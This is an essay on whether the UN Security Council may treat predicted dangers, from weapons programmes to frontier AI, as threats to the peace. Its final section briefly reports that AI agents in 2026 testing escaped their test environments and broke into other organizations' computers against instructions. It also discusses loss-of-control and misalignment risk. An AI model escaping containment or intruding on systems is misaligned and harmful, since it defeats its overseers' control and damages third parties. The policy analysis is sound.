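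After the attacks of September 2001, US Vice President Dick Cheney held that even a 1 per cent chance of an attack with weapons of mass destruction justified striking first, a view that became known as the one percent doctrine. Koh said that this doctrine, combined with Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's remark that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, would let a government treat a scintilla of information as grounds for overwhelming force. Doyle also rejects the doctrine, and points out that it would have justified attacking the Soviet Union and China shortly before they acquired nuclear weapons.

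The best reply is to require some evidence of a danger before multiplying its probability by the harm it could cause. The panel's demand for credible evidence of capability and intent would exclude dangers that someone has merely imagined. A further reply is that the Council must also consider the remote catastrophes its own action could cause. If it counts a one-in-a-million chance that a factory leads to global disaster, it must also count the chance that bombing the factory does, which may well be larger.

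These replies work against invented dangers. They work less well when there is some real evidence of a danger that could kill millions, and specialists disagree in good faith, by a factor of a hundred, about how likely it is. The rule doesn't settle what to do in such cases, so the Council has to fall back on measures that impose little burden or on judgment.

### The risks of acting

Precautionary reasoning usually starts from the worst that could happen if nobody acts, but sanctions and wars have worst cases too. Stern and Wiener regard the American strategy of 2002, which called for action against threats "before they are fully formed", as the precautionary principle applied to terrorism. They regard the invasion of Iraq as a serious false positive, a response to a danger that was not there. A policy that misses fewer real dangers will raise more false alarms. Stern and Wiener recommend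 applying precaution to precautionary measures as well.

They also note that the American left tends to favour precaution for food and climate and oppose it in security policy, while the right does the opposite. The Bush administration cited incomplete science as a reason to reject the Kyoto Protocol on climate change while it prepared for war on the basis of incomplete intelligence. People seem to support or oppose precaution according to the burdens it imposes and who bears them, which is a decent reason to judge each measure by its consequences rather than by whether it is called precautionary.

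An early strike can also make others strike earlier. Koh described a hall of mirrors, in which each government attacks because it expects the other to attack out of fear of being attacked. A Council decision carries less of this risk than a rule that lets every state decide for itself, because nine members have to agree in public. But a government that expects the Council to vote against it still has a reason to finish its weapon first.

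Defenders of precaution can accept all this and still argue that waiting is sometimes worse. In their view, a weapon's becoming usable is nearly irreversible because nobody dares to act afterwards. *How Nuclear Weapons Change the Doctrine of Self-Defense* (Weise 2012) makes this point about nuclear weapons in general. Doyle applies it to Kuwait, doubting that the coalition would have fought in 1991 if Iraq had been able to destroy distant cities. This is a strong argument for acting before the weapon exists, but it does not establish which measure to take. Doyle himself uses it to praise the sanctions on Iraq.

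Stern and Wiener suggest that governments assess all the risks a measure would reduce or create before they act. In the United States, a White House office already reviews environmental rules this way. Stern and Wiener propose a similar review for counterterrorism, with counterparts in other governments or at the Security Council. The Council has no such body, but one could be quite small and would at least require the sponsors of an embargo to estimate how many people the embargo would kill.

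One moral difficulty would remain after any review. McMahan, in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, agrees with most of Doyle's argument but thinks Doyle largely overlooks a constraint based on who is responsible for the threat. Bombing a half-built factory is likely to kill builders, guards and neighbours who have attacked nobody, and some of them may not know what the building is for.

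### Whose risks count

A permanent member can veto any finding against itself or an ally. Under a loose standard of evidence, the Council would therefore find threats in the laboratories of countries without a powerful protector and overlook larger threats elsewhere. Slaughter and Feinstein more or less concede this. They write that preventive measures are easier to take against a relatively small country than against a major power, and that "the best cannot be the enemy of the good". Their focus on closed societies would also require the Council to vote on which governments lack internal checks, and at least one permanent member would object to such a vote.

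Lango's version is much fairer, since it makes no exception for the permanent members. But it would require the Council to call those members' nuclear arsenals a threat to the peace and act against them. Lango admits that this would take a transformation of the UN's culture, and suggests that the United States should help bring it about.

One answer to the charge of bias is that the Council is already selective, and that inaction also favours someone. Doyle complains that it failed to act over Rwanda and Kosovo, where the evidence was not in doubt. When a law is enforced unequally, the remedy is almost always to enforce it more evenly rather than to stop enforcing it.

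That answer is weaker for precaution than for ordinary enforcement, where the facts limit what a biased member can plausibly say. When members vote on a 1 per cent chance of harm, very few facts can contradict them, so Koh's warning that governments can manipulate flexible standards applies fully. He recalled that the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, just after an unfriendly government had taken power there, and settled on the rescue of medical students as its reason. Koh was discussing states that act alone, and a vote of fifteen governments is a real check. But the five permanent members would still decide which unlikely dangers came to a vote.

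Written reasons would help a little. If the Council had to record the likelihood it assumed and the evidence for it, other governments could hold the Council to the same figure in the next case. Koh's jurisprudence would require roughly this, although the Charter does not oblige the Council to do it.

### The right to peaceful technology

Most dangerous technologies have legitimate uses. Weise lists medicine, power generation and food production among the uses of nuclear technology. Under the strong form of precaution, a government would have to prove that its enrichment plant would never be used to make a bomb. It couldn't, because the plant could be used that way and nobody can prove what a future government will want. The Council would in effect be banning a technology whose peaceful use the Non-Proliferation Treaty describes as an inalienable right.

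Defenders of the right to peaceful nuclear energy sometimes leave out its limits. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the right only "in conformity with Articles I and II", which forbid the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons, so a government secretly designing a bomb cannot rely on it. Judging by the argument over Iran, a valid Council order would probably prevail over the right anyway.

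The practical objection is harder to meet than the legal one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. If the Council treats the technology itself as suspicious, these states gain less by staying in the treaty and opening their plants to inspectors, and the Council may learn less about the danger. But Slaughter and Feinstein fairly complain that the treaty makes it hard to act against a member that obviously wants a bomb until there is clear evidence of a breach. Closer inspection would meet some of that complaint without depriving any state of its reactors.

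### Sanctions on weaker evidence than force?

Fry would accept weaker evidence for sanctions than for force, and several of the writers on prevention take a similar view. Lango holds that a threat too small to be a just cause for military action can still justify non-military measures. Lango puts the burden of proof for force on those who want it, so members must not attack unless they are reasonably certain that the benefits outweigh the harm. Doyle thinks the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 was justified and that an invasion would not have been. On the invented figures for the factory, bombing also needs stronger evidence than the embargo, since its break-even likelihood is more than twenty times as high.

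Acting on precaution is awkward because Article 39 sets the same threshold for sanctions and for force. A finding made on weak evidence to support an export ban therefore also removes one of the obstacles to force. Citing Article 41, as the Council did for North Korea and Iran, reduces the risk that the finding will be used to justify force. It would help more if the Council also recorded that the evidence was incomplete and that force would require a fresh assessment.

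Sanctions are also not always milder than force. Lango imagines that North Korea has sold Syria a nuclear weapon, which is on a ship at sea. Diplomacy might well persuade Syria to give it up, but Lango thinks the least harmful course is to board the ship and seize the weapon while diplomats work to calm the crisis. A broad embargo that lasts ten years could easily kill more people than boarding the ship would. Doyle's blockade also counts as force under the Charter, since Article 42 names blockades among the operations it allows. It makes more sense for the required evidence to rise with a measure's expected harm and with how hard it is to undo, whichever article it falls under.

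Being able to undo a precautionary measure is especially important because the evidence is expected to improve. Stern and Wiener cite the economist Olivier Godard, who objected that the war in Iraq did not match more careful versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one the European Commission issued in 2000. Those versions require measures to be proportionate and provisional, so a regulator revisits a ban when new studies arrive.

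Unless the text sets an end date, Council sanctions continue until the Council votes to lift them, and any permanent member can veto that vote. A precautionary embargo on a suspected nerve gas factory could therefore remain in force even if inspectors later found only pesticide. The Council could avoid this by having the embargo lapse after a year unless members voted to renew it. A single permanent member could then end the embargo by vetoing the renewal. This is a serious weakness if the danger is real, but it is more tolerable while the danger remains unproven.

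## What can the Council do about a danger it does not call a threat?

Council members who doubt that a danger meets Article 39 can still respond without invoking it. The mildest option is to hold a meeting. Lawyers who accept the International Court's Namibia opinion think the Council can go as far as issuing an order that every UN member must obey, although it cannot back the order with sanctions or force until it has found a threat.

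### The steps below Article 39

| Step | Support it needs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Nine votes, no veto | Puts evidence and governments' positions on record |
| Presidential statement | Agreement of all fifteen members | Records a common view and binds nobody |
| Investigation under Article 34 | Nine votes, veto applies | Gathers facts |
| Recommendation under Chapter VI | Nine votes, veto applies | Advises the governments concerned |
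| Decision under Article 25 | Nine votes, veto applies | Binds every UN member, if the Namibia opinion is right |

A weaker step can be harder for the Council to take than a stronger one. Any of the fifteen members can block a presidential statement, but an elected member can only vote against a resolution. A permanent member cannot veto a debate, because the decision about what to discuss is procedural.

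A debate can lead to firmer action. In January 2000 the Council held its first meeting on a disease as a security problem, AIDS in Africa. Negri, in *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532*, quotes the Council's president as saying that members were "exploring a brand-new definition of world security". That July the Council recognized in resolution 1308 that AIDS was a potential risk to stability and security, partly because of its possible effect on peacekeeping troops. The Council has since debated climate change and artificial intelligence in much the same way. The Secretary-General can also raise a danger, because Article 99 covers any matter that in his opinion "may threaten" peace.

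If the Council suspected the nerve gas factory, it could send chemists to examine the building and then recommend that the government accept permanent inspectors. The government could reject that recommendation, but on Nasu's reading of Article 25 it would have to admit the chemists.

With a government's consent, the Council can also send peacekeepers before any fighting starts. It did this in December 1992 on Macedonia's border, when the government feared that the wars in the rest of Yugoslavia would spread. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII, so it did not need to decide whether this danger was a threat to the peace. The troops stayed until early 1999, when China vetoed a renewal shortly after Macedonia had recognized Taiwan.

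### The Namibia opinion

After the First World War, South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In resolution 276 of 1970, the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal and called on all states to avoid dealings with South Africa inconsistent with that declaration. The Council did not find a threat to the peace or invoke Chapter VII. It then asked the International Court what the legal consequences were for other states.

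The Council can use its general powers, according to the International Court of Justice's *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971). Article 24 gives the Council primary responsibility for peace and lists the chapters that contain its specific powers. *Namibia* held that the Council also has general powers to carry out that responsibility, which covers "situations which might lead to a breach of the peace". Identifying such a situation requires a forecast much like the one in Article 34.

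The Court also noted that Article 25, which obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions, does not mention enforcement and comes directly after Article 24, outside Chapter VII. It found that the key paragraphs of resolution 276 were binding, including the one that began "Calls upon". It relied partly on an earlier resolution in the series, in which the Council had recalled members' obligations under Article 25.

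On this reading, the Council could order a government to admit inspectors to the nerve gas factory, or even to stop building it, without finding that the factory was a threat to the peace. It would only need to conclude that the situation might lead to a breach of the peace. It could not, however, impose an embargo. Pobjie (2021) likewise argues in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate* that the Council's general powers allow binding orders but not coercion.

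The distinction is not entirely clear in the Namibia case itself, since a duty to avoid certain dealings with South Africa looks rather like a trade restriction. The Court based that duty on the illegality of South Africa's presence, because states that know a situation is illegal may not help maintain it. The same reasoning would apply to a nerve gas factory in most countries, because they have joined a treaty that bans chemical weapons, but not to a dangerous technology that no law forbids.

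The British government, like the French, at first rejected the Court's view but has since accepted it. The United States still resists it, at least when it dislikes the result. On 25 March 2024 the Council adopted resolution 2728, which demanded an immediate ceasefire in Gaza for the month of Ramadan and the release of all hostages. Fourteen members voted for the resolution and the United States abstained. American officials immediately called it non-binding. South Korea, which had voted for it, also doubted that it was binding, because the Council had neither used the word "decides" nor acted under Chapter VII.

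The next day a British minister, Lord Ahmad, told the House of Lords that the Council had acted under Chapter VI but that its decisions were still binding. According to the parliamentary record, he attributed their binding force to "a convention that goes back to 1971" (Hansard 2024), which must mean the Namibia opinion.

Hannah Birkenkötter answered the American and South Korean objections in *Why Today's UN Security Council Resolution Demanding an Immediate Ceasefire* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). She noted that the Court had treated "calls upon" as binding and argued that "demands" is, if anything, stronger. She also argued that the Council has no reason to write "decides" in such a case, because it cannot create a ceasefire by deciding that there is one.

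Birkenkötter's legal argument is the stronger one. But advisory opinions do not bind governments, and the fighting in Gaza continued through Ramadan. An order outside Chapter VII is most useful when its target accepts it as an order, or when Council members are willing to act under Chapter VII if the target disobeys.

Some lawyers want to rely much more on the Council's general powers. Pobjie quotes Nigel White's argument that the Council was really using Article 24 in several resolutions usually placed under Chapter VII, such as those creating the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda. His argument is hard to accept, because the Council wrote in both tribunal resolutions that it was acting under Chapter VII.

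### Ebola in 2014

In September 2014 Ebola was spreading through Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone, and their presidents had asked the UN for a coordinated response. On 18 September the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which a record 130 countries co-sponsored. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) includes the text. In the preamble, the Council used the verb of Article 39, "determining" that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security.

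The Council said the outbreak was already undermining the stability of the worst-hit countries and, "unless contained", might lead to more civil unrest and social tension, and to worse security. The forecast of unrest was plausible because Liberia and Sierra Leone had both come out of civil wars about a decade earlier. But most of the feared violence had not happened, and the cause was a virus, for which no government was to blame.

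Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon had also just told members that cases of the disease were doubling every three weeks and that the response had to become about twenty times larger. At that pace, the roughly 5,300 cases reported by then would have become about 85,000 within twelve weeks. The actual figure in mid-December was under 20,000, and the epidemic ended with about 28,600. Ban was describing what would happen if nobody did more, and governments then did a great deal more, so the lower figures do not show that his warning was wrong. When prevention succeeds, no one can be sure how bad the danger would have become, which makes it hard to check the Council's record on future dangers.

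The Council asked for surprisingly little after such a strong finding. It encouraged the three governments to speed up diagnosis and isolation, called on other states to lift travel restrictions and send field hospitals, and asked airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the region. It urged governments to follow the temporary recommendations issued for the outbreak under the World Health Organization's rules. It "decided" only to keep the matter on its agenda. Ban set up the UN's emergency health mission himself. The finding served as a warning, and Security Council Report's *S/PRST/2014/24* records that the Council repeated it in a presidential statement later that year.

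Lawyers disagree about whether it was a finding under Article 39. Pobjie thinks it was not, because the Council wrote "threat to international peace and security" where the article has "threat to the peace". Pobjie treats the longer phrase as a separate and lower category. But, as Pobjie acknowledges, the Council used the longer phrase on Somalia, Rwanda and Haiti and then took Chapter VII measures. If the phrase falls short of Article 39, many of the Council's sanctions since the Cold War lack an express determination under that article.

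The simpler explanation of resolution 2177 is that the Council found a threat to the peace and then chose not to use the powers that finding gave it, as Article 39 allows. But members accept the word "determining" more readily when they plan no coercion, so the resolution is weaker support for sanctions over a predicted danger than its wording suggests.

### COVID-19 in 2020

On 23 March 2020, less than two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a ceasefire in every war. On 9 April he told the Council privately that COVID-19 was "a significant threat to the maintenance of international peace and security", according to Security Council Report's *Pandemics and Security* (2020). He listed eight risks, including loss of trust in public institutions, political tension over postponed elections, terrorist attacks while governments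 were distracted, and stalled peace talks. The same month, according to the United Nations, the heads of its food agencies told the Council that the number of people without secure access to food would probably double to about 265 million by the end of the year.

The Council took until 1 July to respond. Negri explains that the United States objected to any mention of the World Health Organization, and China objected to an American reference to transparency. The Council unanimously adopted a compromise, resolution 2532, in which it considered that the "unprecedented extent" of the pandemic was "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security". It took the first phrase from the Ebola resolution and the second from Chapter VI.

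Pobjie suggests that a threat to the peace should be both more likely and more damaging than a situation that merely endangers it. Judged by deaths, the Council had the two labels the wrong way round. COVID-19 had killed about half a million people by July 2020, whereas Ebola had killed about 2,600 when the Council called it a threat. A respectable legal reply is that Article 39 concerns threats to peace, not to health. Ebola was weakening three fragile states at once, while most of the risks Guterres listed from COVID-19 were indirect and might not have led to any particular war.

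Politics probably mattered more than this. In 2014 the governments concerned had asked for help. In 2020 China and the United States were blaming each other for the pandemic, and any stronger word might have sounded like an accusation. Negri cites Maurizio Arcari's suggestion that the wording of Chapter VI was either a way to reach consensus or a deliberate choice of prevention. (It could easily have been both.)

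The Council used a weaker label than in 2014 but asked for more drastic action. It demanded an immediate end to hostilities in all situations on its agenda, and called on all parties to armed conflicts to pause for at least 90 days to let aid through. International Crisis Group reports that members chose the ceasefire because it was clearly part of the Council's job, after one European official warned against trying to "bite off more than it can chew". Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States would not accept limits on their counter-terrorism operations, so the Council exempted those operations.

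Scholars disagree about what kind of act Resolution 2532 was. *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19: A Missed Opportunity?* treats it as a non-binding recommendation under Article 36. Villarreal (2021) also links it more closely to Chapter VI, and notes that it was unclear what would follow once the 90 days had passed. Negri argues that the demand for a ceasefire is a typical provisional measure under Article 40, and that lawyers should classify a resolution by what it requires rather than by its preamble. Pobjie thinks it may be binding under Article 25, but is not sure.

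Negri's view conflicts with the position that Article 40 requires a determination first, which Wood and Sthoeger defend in *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*. The Council could partly avoid this problem because it had already found threats to the peace in many of the wars on its agenda, such as those in Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It could base a ceasefire demand in those wars on the earlier findings and cite the pandemic as the reason for urgency. That would not cover conflicts where it had never made a finding.

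Resolution 2532 is still quite a good model for a danger that members take seriously but cannot agree to call a threat. They can say the danger is likely to endanger international peace and security, choose a measure within the Council's usual work, and ask the Secretary-General to report back. In 2020, however, this approach did not get the Council to act quickly or give armies a reason to obey.

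### Nuclear weapons in orbit

In February 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear device to attack other satellites, but did not claim that any such weapon was in orbit. President Vladimir Putin called the accusation unfounded. Outside the national nuclear programmes, this is the closest the Council has come to considering a technology that nobody has deployed.

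The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids its parties to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but building one on the ground does not breach that ban. The United States and Japan tried to close part of this gap with a draft resolution they first circulated in March 2024. The draft affirmed the treaty's ban and called on states not to develop such weapons "specifically designed to be placed in orbit", according to Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024). In the nerve gas example, this would mean asking governments to stop before the factory had produced anything.

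The sponsors did not name Russia, propose a determination or invoke Chapter VII. Their draft came closest to calling the danger a threat when it said that preventing an arms race in space "would avert a grave danger for international peace and security", a line quoted in PBS's *Russia vetoes UN resolution on preventing nuclear arms race in space*. Much of the text came from treaties and General Assembly resolutions that governments had already accepted. The phrase "calls upon" can be binding, as it was in the Namibia case, but very little else in the draft suggests that the sponsors wanted to create a new legal duty.

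Russia and China wanted the Council to go further and call for urgent measures against weapons of any kind in space. Their amendment failed on 24 April with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention. Thirteen members then voted for the draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, called the draft "absurd and politicized". Japan's ambassador expressed disappointment and stressed that 65 countries had co-sponsored it (Yamazaki (2024), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki*).

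Russia vetoed the draft even though it was not proposed under Chapter VII. A party to a dispute must abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, but this requirement did not apply to Russia because the draft set out a general rule rather than a settlement of a dispute with Russia.

The amendment still shows that Russia and China wanted the Council to address weapons that nobody had yet put in space, and more kinds of them than the sponsors had in mind. All fifteen members were therefore prepared for the Council to address undeployed weapons in some form, but none proposed calling them a threat to the peace.

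An investigation would have been difficult too. The United States had argued in 2018 that no treaty on space weapons could be verified, because most space systems have both civilian and military uses and inspecting them in orbit is not feasible. It also had not published the intelligence behind its accusation.

Russia then proposed its own draft against all weapons in space, which failed in May by the same vote of seven to seven. Arms Control Association's *Security Council Rejects Second Russian Space Resolution* reports that Mallory Stewart, an American official, promised that month to keep raising the matter until Russia gave credible assurances that it had stopped. In December 2024 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted a non-binding resolution on the same subject.

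### Rules adopted in advance

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, thinks the Council should decide what it will do before it knows which government it will be dealing with. In *Priority Steps to Strengthen the Nonproliferation Regime* (2007), he proposed two general resolutions under Chapter VII that would settle beforehand whether a situation is a threat, so that members would not have to argue about it in a crisis.

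Under the first resolution, a state that the IAEA reported for breaking its safeguards agreement would have to suspend enrichment and reprocessing for a set period, but could keep its power stations running. If the agency asked, the Council would also pass a resolution giving inspectors quicker access to people, documents and sites until they could conclude that the state was hiding nothing.

The second resolution covers a state that breaks its safeguards agreement and then leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea did. The Council would declare in advance that such a withdrawal is a threat to international peace and security under Article 39. The state would have to give up the nuclear material and equipment it had obtained as a treaty member.

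In March 2010, *Nuclear Prevention and Red Lines* (Goldschmidt 2010) proposed a version for Iran alone. Strong sanctions would follow automatically, with no further vote, if Iran produced highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium or gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. Uranium is highly enriched at 20 per cent or more, so Iran would have triggered the sanctions by April 2021 at the latest, when it began enriching to 60 per cent.

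The main attraction of a general rule is timing. The Council took thirteen years to impose sanctions on North Korea, and Goldschmidt blames members that delayed or blocked action once they knew whom it would hurt. A general rule would make the consequences certain, which he thinks would deter a government better than possible ones. It might also make governments more willing to report a state. He argues that they didn't send Iran's case to the Council in November 2003 because they feared sanctions would follow. He thinks they would most likely have reported Iran then, instead of in 2006, if they had known that the main result would be a suspension.

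Article 39 is an obstacle to the second resolution because it requires the Council to determine that a threat exists, and here the Council would be doing so before anything had happened. The Council's advance warning to North Korea in October 2006 is not quite a precedent, since the Council still made a separate finding after the nuclear test. A supporter could say that the general practice of cheating and then leaving is already a threat, much as the Council treats terrorism as a general threat. That is arguable, but the Council would then be punishing a particular state without examining that state's case.

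Goldschmidt answers several political objections to his proposal. He says the permanent members would keep their veto, because inspectors would get their extra powers only through a resolution on the particular state, which any of the five could block. This requirement makes the proposal less automatic, and therefore less attractive. To those who say the Council should not impose sanctions outside a specific case, he replies that a temporary suspension is a precaution and not a sanction, though Iran would probably have seen it as one.

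Others object that the Council is not a legislature. NTI's *UN Security Council* notes that members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, have disputed using the Council to make general rules. Their objection has some merit here, because the five permanent members are allowed nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and would be setting stricter terms for everyone else.

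Automatic consequences can also make people more reluctant to issue the finding that sets them off. In early 1993 the IAEA's board avoided the word "non-compliance" about North Korea, because using it would have obliged the board to report the case to the Council. Goldschmidt would treat any special report from the agency's inspectors and director general as a report of non-compliance, whatever words they use. He trusts them because they know the facts best. But a few officials would then decide when a country had to shut down its enrichment plants, and governments would put great pressure on them.

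In resolution 1887 of September 2009, the Council said that cases of non-compliance with non-proliferation obligations should come before it, and that it would then determine whether each one was a threat. It also undertook to deal without delay with any notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members thus agreed to act quickly without committing themselves in advance to a particular outcome.

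The 2015 procedure for restoring sanctions on Iran comes closest to Goldschmidt's idea in practice, but it applied to only one country, which had agreed to it. The procedure bypassed the veto in September 2025, but the dispute that followed suggests that governments would also argue about whether the conditions of a general rule had been met.

Goldschmidt (2024), in *Why is the UN secretary-general so worried about Gaza but not Ukraine?*, tried again with a broader text. He urged Guterres to use Article 99, as he had over Gaza the month before, and ask the Council to decide that any withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty or nuclear test is a threat to international peace and security. This version is fairer because it would also apply to tests by the permanent members, but that makes them less likely to accept it. Goldschmidt expected Russia to veto it but thought a vote would at least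 make China state its position.

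## Could AI systems that do not exist yet be a threat to the peace now?

Scientists and company heads have told the Security Council that AI systems of the next few years could cause a catastrophe. They mean frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, including systems that nobody has built yet. The Council has so far responded with a debate, the mildest step open to it.

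### Five meetings and no determination

The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a What's In Blue briefing from Security Council Report. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired the 2024 meeting (Digital Watch, *9821st meeting*).

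South Korea held the third on 24 September 2025. Its president, Lee Jae Myung, used the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of today's AI to a tiger cub, which might grow into a predator or a beloved companion (United Nations, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*). The comparison suits a prospective threat quite well, because the cub already exists and the danger depends on what it becomes. It works less well for systems nobody has designed, because they do not yet exist in any form.

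On 23 September 2026 France convened the first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The fifth meeting, on 24 November 2026, was an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change, so frontier AI shared the agenda with subjects such as autonomous weapons and disinformation.

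Secretary-General António Guterres told the November debate that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying their risks. He also said the Council had a "special duty" to keep competition over new technology from destabilizing the peace, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He had already called for a global framework on AI risk within a year, as Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported.

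As far as published accounts show, the Council adopted no resolution on AI and made no Article 39 determination at any of the five meetings. Before the 2025 debate, What's In Blue described broad agreement among members that AI could be a "potential threat to international peace and security if misused". The sub-committee on Spain used almost the same words in 1946 for a danger that fell short of Article 39, though the members were probably not alluding to this.

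They disagreed about what the Council should do. Some wanted it to follow the technology closely to prevent threats, while others preferred to leave the subject to the General Assembly and specialized forums. Russia in particular did not want the Council to pre-empt talks elsewhere on autonomous weapons and computer security. Those talks have been slow. A push by around 100 countries to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons failed in Geneva the week before the November debate, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

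The Council also held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI on 2 September 2026, and a new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November. These meetings may help members understand the subject, but they cannot produce an Article 39 determination.

### The permanent members in September 2026

In the General Assembly debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. All five permanent members stated a position on AI at the Security Council's meeting on 23 September. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) summarizes their positions.

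France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous expertise in computing, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Its foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, said that AI should develop no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, and urged governments to write common rules within the UN. The British foreign secretary wanted governments to make sure that AI was safe and its developers transparent, and to get better at preventing accidents. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer international cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security.

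The United States opposed international control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the 2025 debate, the American delegate had listed talk of "so-called 'existential risks'" among the dangers to progress. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must stay in control of AI, but said that each state should set its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus.

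The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) described the main split as between the United States, which rejected international controls, and China, which called for shared governance. This summarizes the speeches accurately, but China's call for cooperation does not mean it would accept a Council order about its own companies.

None of the five seems to have said whether Article 39 applied. France's argument is enough to put AI on the Council's agenda, which requires no determination under that article. Its point about biology and chemistry could help support a determination, because the Council already treats the spread of biological and chemical weapons as a general threat to the peace. If a terrorist group used an AI system to make a pathogen, the Council could act without any new theory of AI. Russia's position is close to a claim of domestic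 jurisdiction. Under the Charter, such a claim cannot block enforcement measures once the Council has made a determination, so Russia has a reason to oppose one even if it accepts that the danger is real.

The company heads who spoke did not ask for enforcement either. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly, but his proposals were modest. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments, common tests and a system for notifying others of serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for common standards and quick reporting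 of incidents. Governments could agree to all of this by treaty, or the Council could recommend it under Chapter VI.

### Bengio's claim about time and likelihood

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, gave the Council a much starker warning. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that leading companies were testing had got out of their test environments and broken into other organizations' computer systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Bengio relied heavily on these incidents. "The dangers are real and imminent," he said, then added that the future "remains uncertain and debated" but that the severity of the risks was extraordinary (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

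Both sentences can be true, since the first is mainly about time and the second about likelihood. A forecaster can say that a river may well not flood, but that if it does, it will flood tonight. Article 39 also requires only that a danger exist, not that harm be certain, so a Council member could accept Bengio's doubts about the future and still find that a threat existed. The article does not require the danger to be "imminent", though Bengio presumably meant the word in its everyday sense.

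It is less clear which dangers he thought were imminent. He may have meant more of the conduct he had just described. That claim is hard to dispute, but a break-in at a company is much less serious than a war. He may instead have meant the three global threats he listed later: catastrophic misuse (by terrorists, for example), concentration of power, and loss of control of AI. In that case, "imminent" depends on a forecast, and he had just said that people disagree about the future.

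The summer's events showed that developers' controls can fail, but not that the next failure would endanger international peace. A Council member who wanted to use the speech as evidence would have to make that connection. The Council made a similar inference about Libya in 1992, but Libya was accused of the Lockerbie bombing, so the inference from past conduct to future danger was much more direct.

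Bengio had been more cautious about timing a year earlier. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, an unofficial transcript of the 2025 debate, records him saying that some AI systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks in as little as five years, or maybe ten. He asked governments to plan for an irreversible loss of control and other dangers "even if their probability is small". He was describing a probabilistic threat, some years off. By September 2026 he had new evidence of agents acting against instructions. That is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it is better evidence that the problem has begun than of when it might become a catastrophe.

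Bengio's main demand was that developers demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to deploy, and he wanted governments to license frontier AI as they do medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. This demand is the strong form of the precautionary principle, and it would apply before the system existed. Altman's position was fairly close. He said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Neither asked the Council to impose such a requirement under Chapter VII.

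Clément Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, was more worried about powerful AI being available only to some. He also warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions. This is useful advice for the Security Council, which has to judge evidence, though a frightening prediction can still be correct.

### Low risk in July, high risk within three years

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its existing models was low. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight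 on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light.

METR described the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. Few Council members would have trusted Hans Blix's reports on Iraq if Iraq could have blocked their publication.

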